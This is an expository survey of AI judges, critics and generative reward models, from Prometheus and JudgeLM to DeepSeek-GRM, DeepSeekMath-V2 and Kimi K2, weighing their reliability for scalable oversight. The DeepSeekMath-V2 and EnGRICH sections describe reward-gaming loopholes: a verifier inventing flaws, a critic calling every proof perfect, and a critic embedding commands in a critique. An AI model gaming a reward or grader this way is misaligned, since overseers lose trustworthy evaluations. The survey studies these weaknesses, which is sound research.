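This problem arises in benchmarks for critiques of visual work. *AesCanvas* (2026) measures how closely a model's critique resembles a reference critique in wording and meaning. A critique can resemble the reference without being good, so people also answer four yes-or-no questions about each one, including whether it is grounded in the image and whether its analysis is useful.

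*Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) compares models' critiques with three human critiques of each post, and uses the humans' agreement with one another as a baseline. This is sensible, because a model shouldn't be penalized for differing from a reviewer as much as other reviewers do. But measures of resemblance can still move in opposite directions. When a new prompt cut one model's critiques from 281 words to 71, closer to the human average of 54, their overlap in wording with the human critiques rose from 0.110 to 0.154, but a measure of similarity in meaning fell from 0.624 to 0.587.

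Another option is to check the critique itself. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a model to check whether the problems a critic reports in a proof are real. In research on recursive critique, people or models criticise critiques of critiques. Either way, somebody still has to decide whether the last check was right.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, study questions that can't have an answer key, mostly in philosophy. They argue that people can often agree on whether an objection is good even when they disagree about the conclusion. Their dataset has 951 critiques of short arguments and uses the considered judgment of a few experts as the ground truth.

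The experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities. Centrality measures how much the argument depends on the point under attack, and strength measures how well the attack succeeds. The team multiplies the two when it scores models. A strong objection to a side issue might get 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the six trivial points would each get very little credit.

One argument in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, because the premise only reports what somebody believes, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the moral claim is hidden in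 the second premise, and the experts all gave it 0.95 or more.

Cooper and Oesterheld both rated 209 of the critiques. On a weighted mix of the qualities, Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's first ratings by an average of 0.14, while those of GPT-5, the best model tested, differed by 0.21. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the top models were getting close to expert level. They also warn that a model could do well for the wrong reasons, since most of the model-written critiques in the dataset are weak and the long ones the researchers wrote are nearly always strong.

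The experts spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their ratings of a sample of 52 critiques, with instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed. Three large disagreements remained, about what a passage meant, how convincing an intuition was, and whether the original argument had already allowed for the objection.

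## Prometheus and other open evaluators trained on GPT-4's judgments

Telling the evaluator beforehand what to look for can reduce disagreements like these. Users of Prometheus, which appeared in the same month as Auto-J, do this by writing a scoring rubric. The rubric names one quality, such as whether a text is formal enough to send to one's boss, and describes what earns each score from 1 to 5. Users also supply a reference answer that would deserve a 5. Prometheus writes feedback before it gives a score.

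### Training data written to order

Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 write almost all of the training data.

1. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics, and GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000.
2. GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions to suit each rubric, or 20,000 in all.
3. For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote five answers, one to deserve each score from 1 to 5, with feedback explaining the score. It also wrote a second top-scoring answer to serve as the reference.

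This made 100,000 graded answers, which the team used to train versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

GPT-4 wrote each answer to fit a score it had been given. For a score of 2, it was asked for a poor answer, and the result may not resemble the poor answers that models give when they aren't asked for one. When GPT-4 later graded similar test answers, its scores correlated with the intended ones at only 0.74, so it had either written some answers that didn't fit their intended scores or misgraded some. Prometheus reached 0.86, which Kim and colleagues call unsurprising because they had trained it on the same kind of data.

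Training without reference answers lowered the smaller Prometheus's score on these test answers the most, from 0.86 to 0.64. Training without written feedback lowered it to 0.67, and training without rubrics lowered it to 0.84.

### A correlation of 0.897, and a larger test

In the best-known result, Prometheus's scores correlated with human scores at 0.897, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. People also preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's in 59% of comparisons. They mainly complained that GPT-4's feedback was too general and that Prometheus's was too harsh.

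The correlations come from 45 answers, none about code or mathematics. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval around 0.897 is about 0.82 to 0.94, so the lead over GPT-4 is not statistically meaningful.

The original Prometheus did much worse on a larger test. For the Prometheus 2 paper, Kim and colleagues compared evaluators with human scores on FLASK, a benchmark with 2,000 answers and 12 rubrics. The original Prometheus had a correlation of 0.449 with the human scores, and its large lead over GPT-3.5, which reached 0.450, had disappeared. A newer version of GPT-4 reached 0.679.

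### Prometheus 2 merges two judges

According to the abstract of the Prometheus 2 paper, concerns about "transparency, controllability, and affordability" motivate open evaluators. The first Prometheus paper estimated that using GPT-4 to grade a few models in four sizes on 1,000 test items could cost over $2,000.

The original Prometheus could only score one answer at a time. To teach the new version to choose between two, the team paired up the five answers to each instruction, which gives ten pairs, and had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed. They then trained one copy of an open model to score and another to choose, and merged the two by combining their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In the simplest version,

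θ = α × θ(scoring) + (1 − α) × θ(choosing).

If a weight is 0.2 in the scoring model and 0.6 in the choosing model, and α is 0.5, the merged weight is 0.4. The final models use a variant of this called DARE-Linear.

Merging worked better than training one model on both tasks. With the larger base model, Mixtral, the merged judge averaged 0.670 on three scoring benchmarks and 79.2% on three choosing benchmarks, compared with 0.595 and 75.3% for joint training. Merging two scoring models, or two choosing models, didn't help, so averaging alone doesn't explain the gain. Kim and colleagues say they can't fully account for it.

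The table shows results on all eight benchmarks for the larger Prometheus 2 model. The first four rows are correlations with GPT-4's scores, and the rest are rates of agreement on which answer is better, with ties excluded.

| Benchmark | Standard | Mixtral before training | Prometheus 2 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna Bench | GPT-4 | 0.566 | 0.685 | 0.694 |
| MT Bench | GPT-4 | 0.551 | 0.665 | 0.717 |
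| FLASK | GPT-4 | 0.483 | 0.659 | 0.736 |
| Feedback Bench | GPT-4 | 0.673 | 0.898 | 0.788 |
| HHH Alignment | People | 77.4% | 85.5% | 94.6% |
| MT Bench (human) | People | 71.4% | 72.0% | 77.7% |
| Auto-J's test set | People | 73.5% | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| Preference Bench | GPT-4 | 84.0% | 90.7% | 89.9% |

Prometheus 2 was the best open evaluator of its time on these tests. But it beat Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus only on Feedback Bench and Preference Bench, which the team built in the same way as the model's training data. On MT Bench's human judgments, the training raised Mixtral's score by about half a point. On FLASK, Prometheus 2's correlation with human ratings was 0.555, an improvement on the first Prometheus and close to Claude's 0.573.

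### Five other open evaluators

Meta's Shepherd learned from feedback written by people, unlike the other evaluators in this section, which learned from another model's judgments. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter critic on replies to Stack Exchange and Reddit answers and on 1,317 examples from paid reviewers. They used votes to filter out bad replies. Shepherd writes critiques without scores, and its stated purpose is to help models refine their output.

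The other four come from China.

- **PandaLM.** Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *PandaLM*, a different group based mainly at Peking University and Westlake University, trained their judge on 300,000 verdicts from GPT-3.5. It picks the better of two answers and briefly says why, and the team built it to help developers choose training settings, such as the learning rate, without paying for a commercial judge or sending it their data.
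- **JudgeLM.** Researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence used GPT-4's judgments on 100,000 questions. The judge scores two answers and can then explain the scores, and *JudgeLM* stresses speed (5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight GPUs), low cost, privacy and reproducibility.
- **CritiqueLLM.** Ke, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *CritiqueLLM*, from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, had GPT-4 write critiques with the help of reference answers that people had checked, then rewrite them so that they no longer mentioned the references. The model scores or compares answers and explains its verdicts, and the team wanted to avoid the cost, instability and data leaks of commercial models, and to supply feedback that improves other models.
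- **CompassJudger-1.** Cao, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *CompassJudger-1*, pooled about 900,000 examples at Shanghai AI Laboratory, and had the open model Qwen2.5-72B redo outdated judgments. The result can score, compare, critique and do ordinary chat tasks, and the team cites the expense of human graders and commercial models.

### Is cheap evaluation a Chinese aim?

The complaint about GPT-4's price in the Prometheus papers would fit in any of the four Chinese papers. So would the complaint that a commercial model can change without notice, which appears in several of the Chinese papers. These papers therefore don't support the idea that Chinese teams wanted cheap evaluation while teams elsewhere had loftier goals.

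PandaLM, JudgeLM and CritiqueLLM all emphasize the risk of leaking data to a model's owner, while Kim and colleagues object to a for-profit company controlling how researchers evaluate models. Neither concern has much to do with supervising systems that people can't check.

A team's access to the best models probably explains more than its country does. OpenAI had GPT-4 and didn't need a cheap imitation of it, while academic groups in Daejeon and Beijing were paying by the word for a model they couldn't inspect. The comparison is limited because Prometheus was largely Korean and Shepherd is the only evaluator here from an American company. Shepherd was built for neither cheap evaluation nor scalable oversight. At least one Chinese-led project, the CriticEval benchmark from Lan and colleagues, named scalable oversight as a goal.

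### Can a copy of GPT-4 supervise something stronger?

There is a simple argument that a judge distilled from GPT-4 can't supervise models stronger than GPT-4, whatever its developers' motives.

1. Training rewards the judge for reproducing GPT-4's verdicts, right or wrong.
2. So the judge doesn't become more accurate than GPT-4.
3. Judging work takes roughly the ability needed to produce it, so GPT-4 misses many of the mistakes that stronger models make.
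4. So the judge misses them too, and can't reliably supervise those models.

The first premise is true of JudgeLM but not of every judge. When GAIR trained Auto-J, it kept only the GPT-4 pairwise verdicts that matched human ones, which removed many of GPT-4's errors. But filtering can't add what GPT-4 missed. If GPT-4 overlooks a type of bug, the examples containing it tend to drop out of the training data, and the judge never learns about it. The filter also needs people who can recognise the better answer, and few can when the models are stronger than they are.

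*Self-Judge*, from the National University of Singapore, describes how to train a judge without GPT-4's scores. A model grades its own answers by comparing them with reference answers, then learns to give similar grades without seeing the references. The resulting judge outperformed judges distilled from GPT-4, but *Self-Judge* measures performance by correlation with GPT-4's grades. The result therefore shows that a judge can grade like GPT-4 without being trained to copy it, but can't show that a judge surpassed GPT-4.

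The second premise is too strong, because a student can outperform its teacher if the teacher's mistakes are partly random. For PandaLM, Wang and colleagues discarded verdicts that GPT-3.5 reversed when the order of the answers was swapped. The Harbin-led team of Huang and colleagues later found that the 7-billion-parameter PandaLM matched human labels 69.0% of the time on its own test set, compared with 64.4% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 reached 70.0% when told to reason first, so the prompt accounted for some of the gap. Filtering out a teacher's inconsistent verdicts is useful, but it doesn't help with mistakes that the teacher makes every time.

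The third premise has some support. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) ranked 15 models by how well they answered requests and again by how well they judged answers. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 on a set of hard, mostly technical requests and 0.84 on a more open-ended set. However, GPT-4o supplied the standard for both rankings, so a model with similar preferences to GPT-4o's would do well on both. Even a perfect correlation would only mean that models that answer better also judge better, not that a model can't judge work it couldn't produce.

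A reference answer can make judging a response much easier than producing one, as the Prometheus experiments show. But GPT-4 wrote the references used to train Prometheus, and nobody has a reference for a problem that only the stronger model can solve. A decisive check, such as running the median function on a list of even length, can also make judging much easier. Such checks are the best objection to the argument, but the objection applies only to tasks that have them and to judges that use them.

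An experiment at the American company Salesforce bears on the conclusion without relying on GPT-4's labels. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems from weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of them. They then tested the judges on answers from stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair had one right and one wrong answer from the same model, identified using the answer key. All the judges did worse on the stronger models' answers, whichever training method the team used. Retraining on those answers helped, so part of the problem was that the judges hadn't been trained on answers like them. Judges trained on strong answers did fairly well on weak ones.

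The argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that a distilled judge will catch a stronger model's mistakes, however closely the judge agrees with GPT-4, though it doesn't prove that the judge never can.

### Judges outside their training format

Many of these judges have trouble even when evaluating models no stronger than themselves. Huang and colleagues tested four of them on one another's test sets. The first three columns show how often each judge picked the right verdict, and the last shows how well its scores correlated with the intended scores.

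| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM (7B) | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM (7B) | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J (13B) | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus (13B) | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

Prometheus's results in the first three columns come from scoring each answer separately and comparing the scores. When the team asked it to choose between the answers directly, it was right only 25% of the time on JudgeLM's test.

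The largest drops come when a judge trained to score answers is tested on choosing between them, or the reverse. The judges trained to choose transferred better to one another's tests, and Auto-J even beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. Auto-J was also trained to score, which may be why it did best of the three on Prometheus's test.

The judges also tended not to follow new instructions. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their old format when asked to explain before deciding. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82% to 69%. The smaller Prometheus model, from a project built around custom criteria, scored between 45% and 51% at spotting false statements in HaluEval, a test with two possible verdicts, while GPT-4 scored between 72% and 85%.

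To support their view that these judges had become narrow classifiers, Huang and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a much older kind of model about a twentieth of the size, on the same data. DeBERTa, which can't write explanations, scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, against 82.4% for a 7-billion-parameter language model the team trained in the usual way. The two models agreed with each other far more than either did with GPT-4, which suggests they had picked up similar shortcuts. DeBERTa did much worse on Auto-J's test, possibly because many of the examples were too long for it.

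The team still found a use for such judges. They estimated a judge's confidence from how sharply it favoured particular words as it wrote, adjusted for how the model behaved before judge training, and passed the half of the cases where it was least confident to GPT-4. This raised JudgeLM's average across four test sets from 69.7% to 77.5%, just short of GPT-4's 78.9%, for half the price. The arrangement works well for everyday grading, but in oversight the worrying mistakes are the ones the judge makes confidently, and those are never passed to GPT-4.

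Kim and colleagues concede in the Prometheus 2 paper that an open judge trained in one or two formats loses the flexibility to work in others. Later teams have tried to prevent this by mixing in other data. When Cao and colleagues raised the share of bare verdicts in the 7-billion-parameter CompassJudger-1's training data from 66% to 83%, its score on the popular benchmark RewardBench stayed at 0.83, but its score on their own, more varied benchmark fell from 0.70 to 0.44.

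Judge models don't seem to be inevitably narrow. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) reports that RISE-Judge, a 32-billion-parameter judge, did about as well on general benchmarks as the ordinary chat version of the same model. But when the CompassJudger team tested RISE-Judge on following precise instructions, it scored 63%, compared with 80% for the chat version and 79% for the team's own new judge.

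### Open judges against prompted frontier models

That new judge is CompassJudger-2, which Zhang, Cao and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University presented in a paper of the same name in July 2025. They had Qwen2.5-72B write judgments and kept those that matched known correct labels. They compared the resulting judge with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, two much larger open models with no special training as judges.

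| Benchmark (July 2025) | CompassJudger-2 7B | CompassJudger-2 32B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgerBenchV2 | 60.5 | 62.2 | 64.4 | 61.4 |
| JudgeBench | 63.1 | 65.5 | 59.7 | 66.0 |
| RMB | 73.9 | 73.0 | 78.2 | 75.6 |
| RewardBench | 91.0 | 92.6 | 85.2 | 84.7 |
| Average | 72.1 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 71.9 |

The specialised judges' lead depends entirely on RewardBench, which Zhang and colleagues themselves describe as outdated and prone to overfitting. Without it, the averages are 65.8 and 66.9 for the two CompassJudgers, 67.4 for DeepSeek-V3 and 67.7 for Qwen3-235B. JudgerBenchV2 slightly favours DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, because its answer key is a majority vote that includes both models.

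Even so, the 7-billion-parameter judge came impressively close for its size. The chat model it started from averaged 57.3 on the four benchmarks, so judge training added about 15 points, compared with only 2.5 at 32 billion parameters. Specialised training seems most useful to people who need a small model, which fits the original aim of saving money.

The comparison included no closed frontier models, and much stronger models of both kinds have appeared since. An earlier comparison, from October 2024, did include GPT-4o. The largest CompassJudger-1 model scored 85.4% on RewardBench, and GPT-4o scored 86.7%. On pairs of answers that users had voted on, CompassJudger-1 trailed GPT-4o in English (61.4% to 66.4%) and roughly matched it in Chinese (61.2% to 60.8%). In November 2025, Liu and colleagues cited several studies in which frontier models that were only prompted to judge competed with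 reward models trained for the task.

Open judges were meant to solve the problem of cost, but it was still a problem in 2026. *Beyond Leaderboards* (October 2026) describes tests of models on practical jobs such as converting files. In one test, 1,802 calls to judge models cost more than twice as much as converting the files. In another, a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at a setting meant to make its output repeatable. According to *Beyond Leaderboards*, trained judges such as Prometheus agree better with people, but the results still depend on which judge is used.

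## Generative reward models and critiques as a training signal

Developers can also use a judge's scores to train a model, by rewarding the attempts that score highly. Since 2024, several teams in the United States and China have developed reward models that write a critique before giving a score. Teams have only tested some of these reward models or used them to pick answers, but they have used others to train a model that then did very well in mathematics contests.

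### What makes a reward model generative

A scalar reward model is a language model with a different final layer, which turns the model's internal state into one number. It takes a request x and a response y and outputs r(x, y), which is the same each time the model is run on that pair.

A generative reward model keeps its ability to write. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, describe it in two steps:

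C ~ r_θ(x, y₁, …, yₙ), then (S₁, …, Sₙ) = f(C).

The model, with weights θ, samples a critique C of one or more responses, and a simple function f extracts the scores S from the text. Because the critique is sampled, a second run may produce new points and different scores, so combining the results of many runs can improve accuracy.

In an intermediate design, which Liu and colleagues call semi-scalar, the model writes a critique, and a separate layer then turns the request, response and critique into a number.

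Writing a critique takes much more compute than returning a score, and in GAIR's tests of Auto-J, a scalar model trained on the same pairs was about as accurate. Generative reward models therefore need some other advantage, such as catching subtle mistakes, handling unfamiliar tasks or improving with extra compute.

### Google DeepMind's verifiers

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, mostly at Google DeepMind, trained models to check solutions to mathematics and word-manipulation problems. The verifier writes a rationale that goes through the solution step by step, then answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability it gives to "Yes", averaged over K rationales:

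r(x, y) = (1/K) × [p(Yes | x, y, v₁) + … + p(Yes | x, y, v_K)],

where v₁ to v_K are the rationales. K is normally 32.

Suppose K is 3 and the verifier checks the median function from earlier, which is wrong for lists of even length. In the first rationale, the verifier tries `[3, 1, 2]`, finds no problem, and gives a probability of 0.60 that the function is correct. In the second, it only comments on the sorting and gives 0.55. In the third, it tries `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, finds the bug, and gives 0.02. The score is the average, (0.60 + 0.55 + 0.02) / 3 = 0.39. Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, but averaging lets one probability near 0 outweigh two just above 0.5. A majority vote would have passed the function by two to one.

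In one of the paper's examples, a customer cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to three streaming services at $10 each, with 20% off two of them. The solution leaves out one of the discounted services, so it calculates his savings as $42 instead of $34. A scalar verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier detected the missing charge and gave it a score of 0.0015.

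Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the training rationales, so the team didn't need people to write them. The team showed it a correct solution and kept the rationales that reached the right verdict. The correct solution matters because a model that guesses between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time, so filtering on the verdict alone would keep many bad rationales.

With best-of-N selection, a verifier based on Gemma 2, a smaller and weaker model, raised the share of grade-school problems that Gemini 1.0 Pro solved from 73% to 93.4%. On the word-manipulation tasks, the share solved rose from 5% to 45.3%.

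These gains are relative to taking a single answer, so they include the benefit of having any verifier at all. Results on four sets of MMLU mathematics questions separate that benefit from the rest of the gain. The team trained both verifiers only on grade-school problems.

| Questions | One answer | Scalar verifier picks | Generative verifier picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
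| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Most of the improvement came from picking among many answers. Writing rationales added another 0.5 to 3.5 points, with the largest gains on the harder subjects. This is encouraging for oversight, where the evaluator has to judge work harder than anything in its training.

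On competition problems, the generative verifier matched the scalar verifier's best-of-32 result with about five solutions, 6.4 times fewer. This doesn't necessarily save compute, because the generative verifier usually writes 32 rationales for each solution, or about 160 in all.

Zhang and colleagues tested the verifier only as a way to pick answers, and left its use in reinforcement learning to future work.

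### Two other American designs

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), a team with members at Databricks and the University of California, San Diego, chose the semi-scalar design in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*. On RewardBench, their models picked the better of two answers more often than ordinary scalar models, by 4.65 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter base model and 5.84 with a 70-billion-parameter one.

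The DeepSeek team later built a version of this design and found that sampling eight critiques instead of one raised the model's average score by only 0.3 points. The critiques varied a lot between samples, but the final numbers hardly did. This suggests the numbers depended little on what the critiques said, which would fit the finding that Auto-J was just as accurate without its critiques.

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) at SynthLabs and Stanford University trained a fully generative model from ordinary human preferences. The model writes reasoning about two answers and picks one. They then used DPO to make reasoning that led to the right choice more likely than reasoning that led to the wrong one.

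The generative model's main advantage was on unfamiliar data. After training on pairs of solutions to mathematics, code and logic problems, scalar models judged about 94% of new pairs from the same source correctly, and the generative model 90.2%. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, a different source, the generative model scored 87.2%, while the standard scalar model did worse than chance. A version that gave its verdict without reasoning scored 70.8%, so the reasoning seems to have helped here.

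The same experiments are evidence against distilling a stronger model's explanations. An 8-billion-parameter model trained entirely on GPT-4's reasoning scored 70.5% on RewardBench, compared with about 77% when it trained on its own successful reasoning. Mahan and colleagues suspect that reasoning written by another model, or with the answer already known, doesn't match how the model being trained reasons on a new problem.

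They didn't train a chat model on these rewards either, and list reward hacking as something to study next.

### How DeepSeek-GRM scores a response

DeepSeek-GRM extends this approach to general requests, which often have no correct answer to check against. Its main version has 27 billion parameters and is built on Google's open model Gemma 2. It judges any number of responses to a request in three steps.

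1. It writes principles, the criteria that matter for this particular request.
2. It critiques each response according to those principles.
3. It gives each response a score from 1 to 10.

Unlike Prometheus, which gets its criteria from users, DeepSeek-GRM must generate suitable ones each time. In a first experiment, letting an untrained Gemma 2 write its own principles raised its accuracy on a set of difficult chat questions from 59.1% to 64.0%. Giving it only those GPT-4o-written principles that had led to correct judgments raised accuracy to 68.0%. That filter used the correct answers, so the result shows that better principles existed but leaves open whether Gemma 2 could find them.

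In the first of two training stages, models wrote principles, critiques and scores for responses that already had preference labels. The team kept the outputs whose scores agreed with the labels, dropped questions that the model always got right, and trained on the rest. The second stage used reinforcement learning. The model received a reward of +1 when it gave the best response the highest score and −1 when it didn't. When there was only one response, the model's score had to match the labelled score.

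Neither stage rewards good principles or critiques directly. A model can earn +1 with a false criticism as long as the best response gets the highest score, and the human checks described earlier found many correct verdicts with poor critiques. The team also found that when it told the model the correct answer during data collection, the model sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks.

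To use more computing, the system shuffles the responses, repeats the three steps many times and adds up the scores. A second reward model, called the meta RM, predicts which judgments are likely to be correct, and the system counts only the better half. Suppose four samples give responses A and B these scores:

| Sample | A | B | Kept by the meta RM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | Yes |
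| 3 | 5 | 9 | No |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | No |

B wins 29 to 24 when all four are added up. If the meta RM drops the last two, A wins 15 to 11. The meta RM is an ordinary scalar model, so it outputs no reasons for keeping or dropping a written critique.

Liu and colleagues averaged accuracy over four sets of test questions:

| Evaluator | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 trained as an ordinary judge | 67.0 | 67.6 | |
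| Their version of Critique-out-Loud | 68.5 | 68.8 | |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM with the meta RM | | 72.0 | 72.8 |

GPT-4o scored 71.3 on the same tests. Most of DeepSeek-GRM's improvement came from the first eight samples. Going from 8 to 32 samples quadrupled the compute and added less than a point. On RewardBench alone, DeepSeek-GRM with 32 samples and no meta RM did about as well as a 671-billion-parameter model trained similarly.

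The scalar design still did better where answers are objectively right or wrong. On those questions, a scalar model built from the same base scored 66.7%, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8%, or 63.2% with 32 samples and the meta RM. DeepSeek-GRM had a higher average because it did fairly well on everything.

All of these results measure how well the model picks the better response. The paper suggests using DeepSeek-GRM in reinforcement learning as future work, so it doesn't show that a chat model trained on its scores would improve.

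### DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier and meta-verifier

Seven months later, another DeepSeek team did train a model against its own critic. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that a correct final answer can come from bad reasoning. Many proofs also have no final answer to check against a key.

The team collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of them 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound but with small errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). A verifier then learned to list a proof's problems and predict its score. If the experts gave a score s and the verifier gave s′, it earned

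R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

This reward has an obvious loophole. The verifier can correctly give a bad proof 0, invent a flaw to explain the score and earn full marks. To close it, the team had experts grade the verifier's analyses, and trained a meta-verifier to predict those grades. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported flaws are real and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became

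R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_format checks the layout. If all the reported flaws are invented, R_meta should be 0, which cancels the credit for the right score. If only some are, it should be 0.5, which halves the credit.

The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores. But the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, so some of the increase may come from learning what gets a high rating. Expert grades of the analyses before and after training would have been more convincing.

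The prover, the model that writes proofs, also has to assess its own work. Its reward is

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z),

where R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z measures the self-assessment, by multiplying how close the prover's own score is to the verifier's by the meta-verifier's grade. Assume that the format is right and the meta-verifier gives full marks. The rewards are then:

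| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover always gets a higher reward for admitting a failure than for hiding it, provided the verifier can detect the failure. But a better proof with an inflated self-assessment (0.50) still gets a higher reward than a worthless proof with an honest one (0.24), so the prover's main incentive is to produce better proofs.

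As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the verifier needs new labelled examples. The team eventually automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported problems, the proof gets a score of 1. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human labelling, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

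For the hardest contest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. It then used these analyses to revise the best proofs, stopping when one passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Human mathematicians marked the results.

| Contest | Result | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | 73.8% |
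| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 11 of 12 solved, small errors in the other | 98.3% |

The first two are gold-medal scores. On the Putnam, the model scored 118 out of 120, above the best human score of 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify the real errors in its proof.

These results are much stronger evidence than the team's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems. DeepSeekMath-V2 won in every category there, but its own verifier did the marking, which presumably favours a prover trained to score well on it. The contest results also don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed, because the paper doesn't report how a prover trained without one performs.

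### When precision becomes a reward

The meta-verifier measures something close to MetaCritique's precision score, which is the share of a critique's statements that are true. The meta-verifier is coarser and scores only the flaws a critique alleges. If a critique alleges five flaws and four are real, its precision is 0.8, but the meta-verifier gives it 0.5, as it does for any mixture of real and invented flaws.

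It doesn't measure recall, because its instructions are to accept an analysis that finds no errors even if the proof contains obvious ones. That is fine for measurement, since readers can check recall in the next column of a table. But it would not work as the only reward, because the verifier could get the maximum score by calling every proof perfect.

DeepSeek's formula avoids this by multiplying the meta-verifier's grade by R_score. If the experts gave a proof 0 and the verifier finds nothing wrong with it, R_score is 0 and so is the reward. The experts' label therefore partly serves the purpose of a reference critique in MetaCritique, but nobody has to list the flaws.

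The reward encourages the verifier to find one fatal error but not to look for others. One fatal error justifies a score of 0, so reporting a second adds no reward and risks a lower grade if the report is wrong. This suits proofs, since one fatal error is enough to reject them, but it would work less well for a legal memo or a large program, where the author needs to know about all the serious problems.

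Rewarding recall has the opposite problem, because it encourages padding. *EnGRICH*, the 2026 method that compares critiques with human feedback, discourages padding by requiring the model that splits a critique into claims to keep vague praise, unsupported assertions and every repetition. Each one counts as another claim, so a critic that repeats itself gets a lower F1 score. The method's instructions also require treating the critique as data, which should make it harder for a critic to raise its score by putting commands in the critique.

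### Kimi K2 as its own critic

In July 2025, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open model that acted as a critic in its own training. In the announcement, Moonshot distinguishes tasks with verifiable rewards, such as mathematics and competitive programming, from tasks without them, such as writing a research report. For the second kind, the model judges its own outputs against rubrics, and those judgments become its rewards.

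In *Kimi K2*, a summary of Moonshot's technical report, Nain explains that the team first trained the model as a critic on public and in-house preference data. The model then answered a wide range of prompts and compared its own answers. For mathematics and code, the rewards came from known solutions or unit tests instead, according to *Born To Be Agentic*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

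A model that grades itself could easily become more confident without becoming any better. To guard against this, Moonshot keeps updating the critic using the model's attempts at verifiable tasks, where the right verdict is known. The hope, similar to the one behind OpenAI's prover-verifier games, is that skill at judging checkable work carries over to work that nobody can check. This seems plausible for some shared skills, such as noticing a contradiction, but unit tests can't be used to train a critic to judge whether a research report is insightful.

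### Systems from 2026

By October 2026, researchers were applying critics to AI agents that improve software or other AI systems. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from the American company Meta and Penn State University, trained critics to predict whether a proposed change to a machine-learning program would improve it. The agent can find out for certain by running the experiment, but that is slow and expensive.

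The team labelled about 28,000 proposed changes by running them. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote critiques for part of this data, and the team kept those that matched the real outcome. The team trained the critics on these critiques, then with reinforcement learning. The larger critic correctly predicted whether a change would be an improvement, a tie or a loss 63.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% for Gemini.

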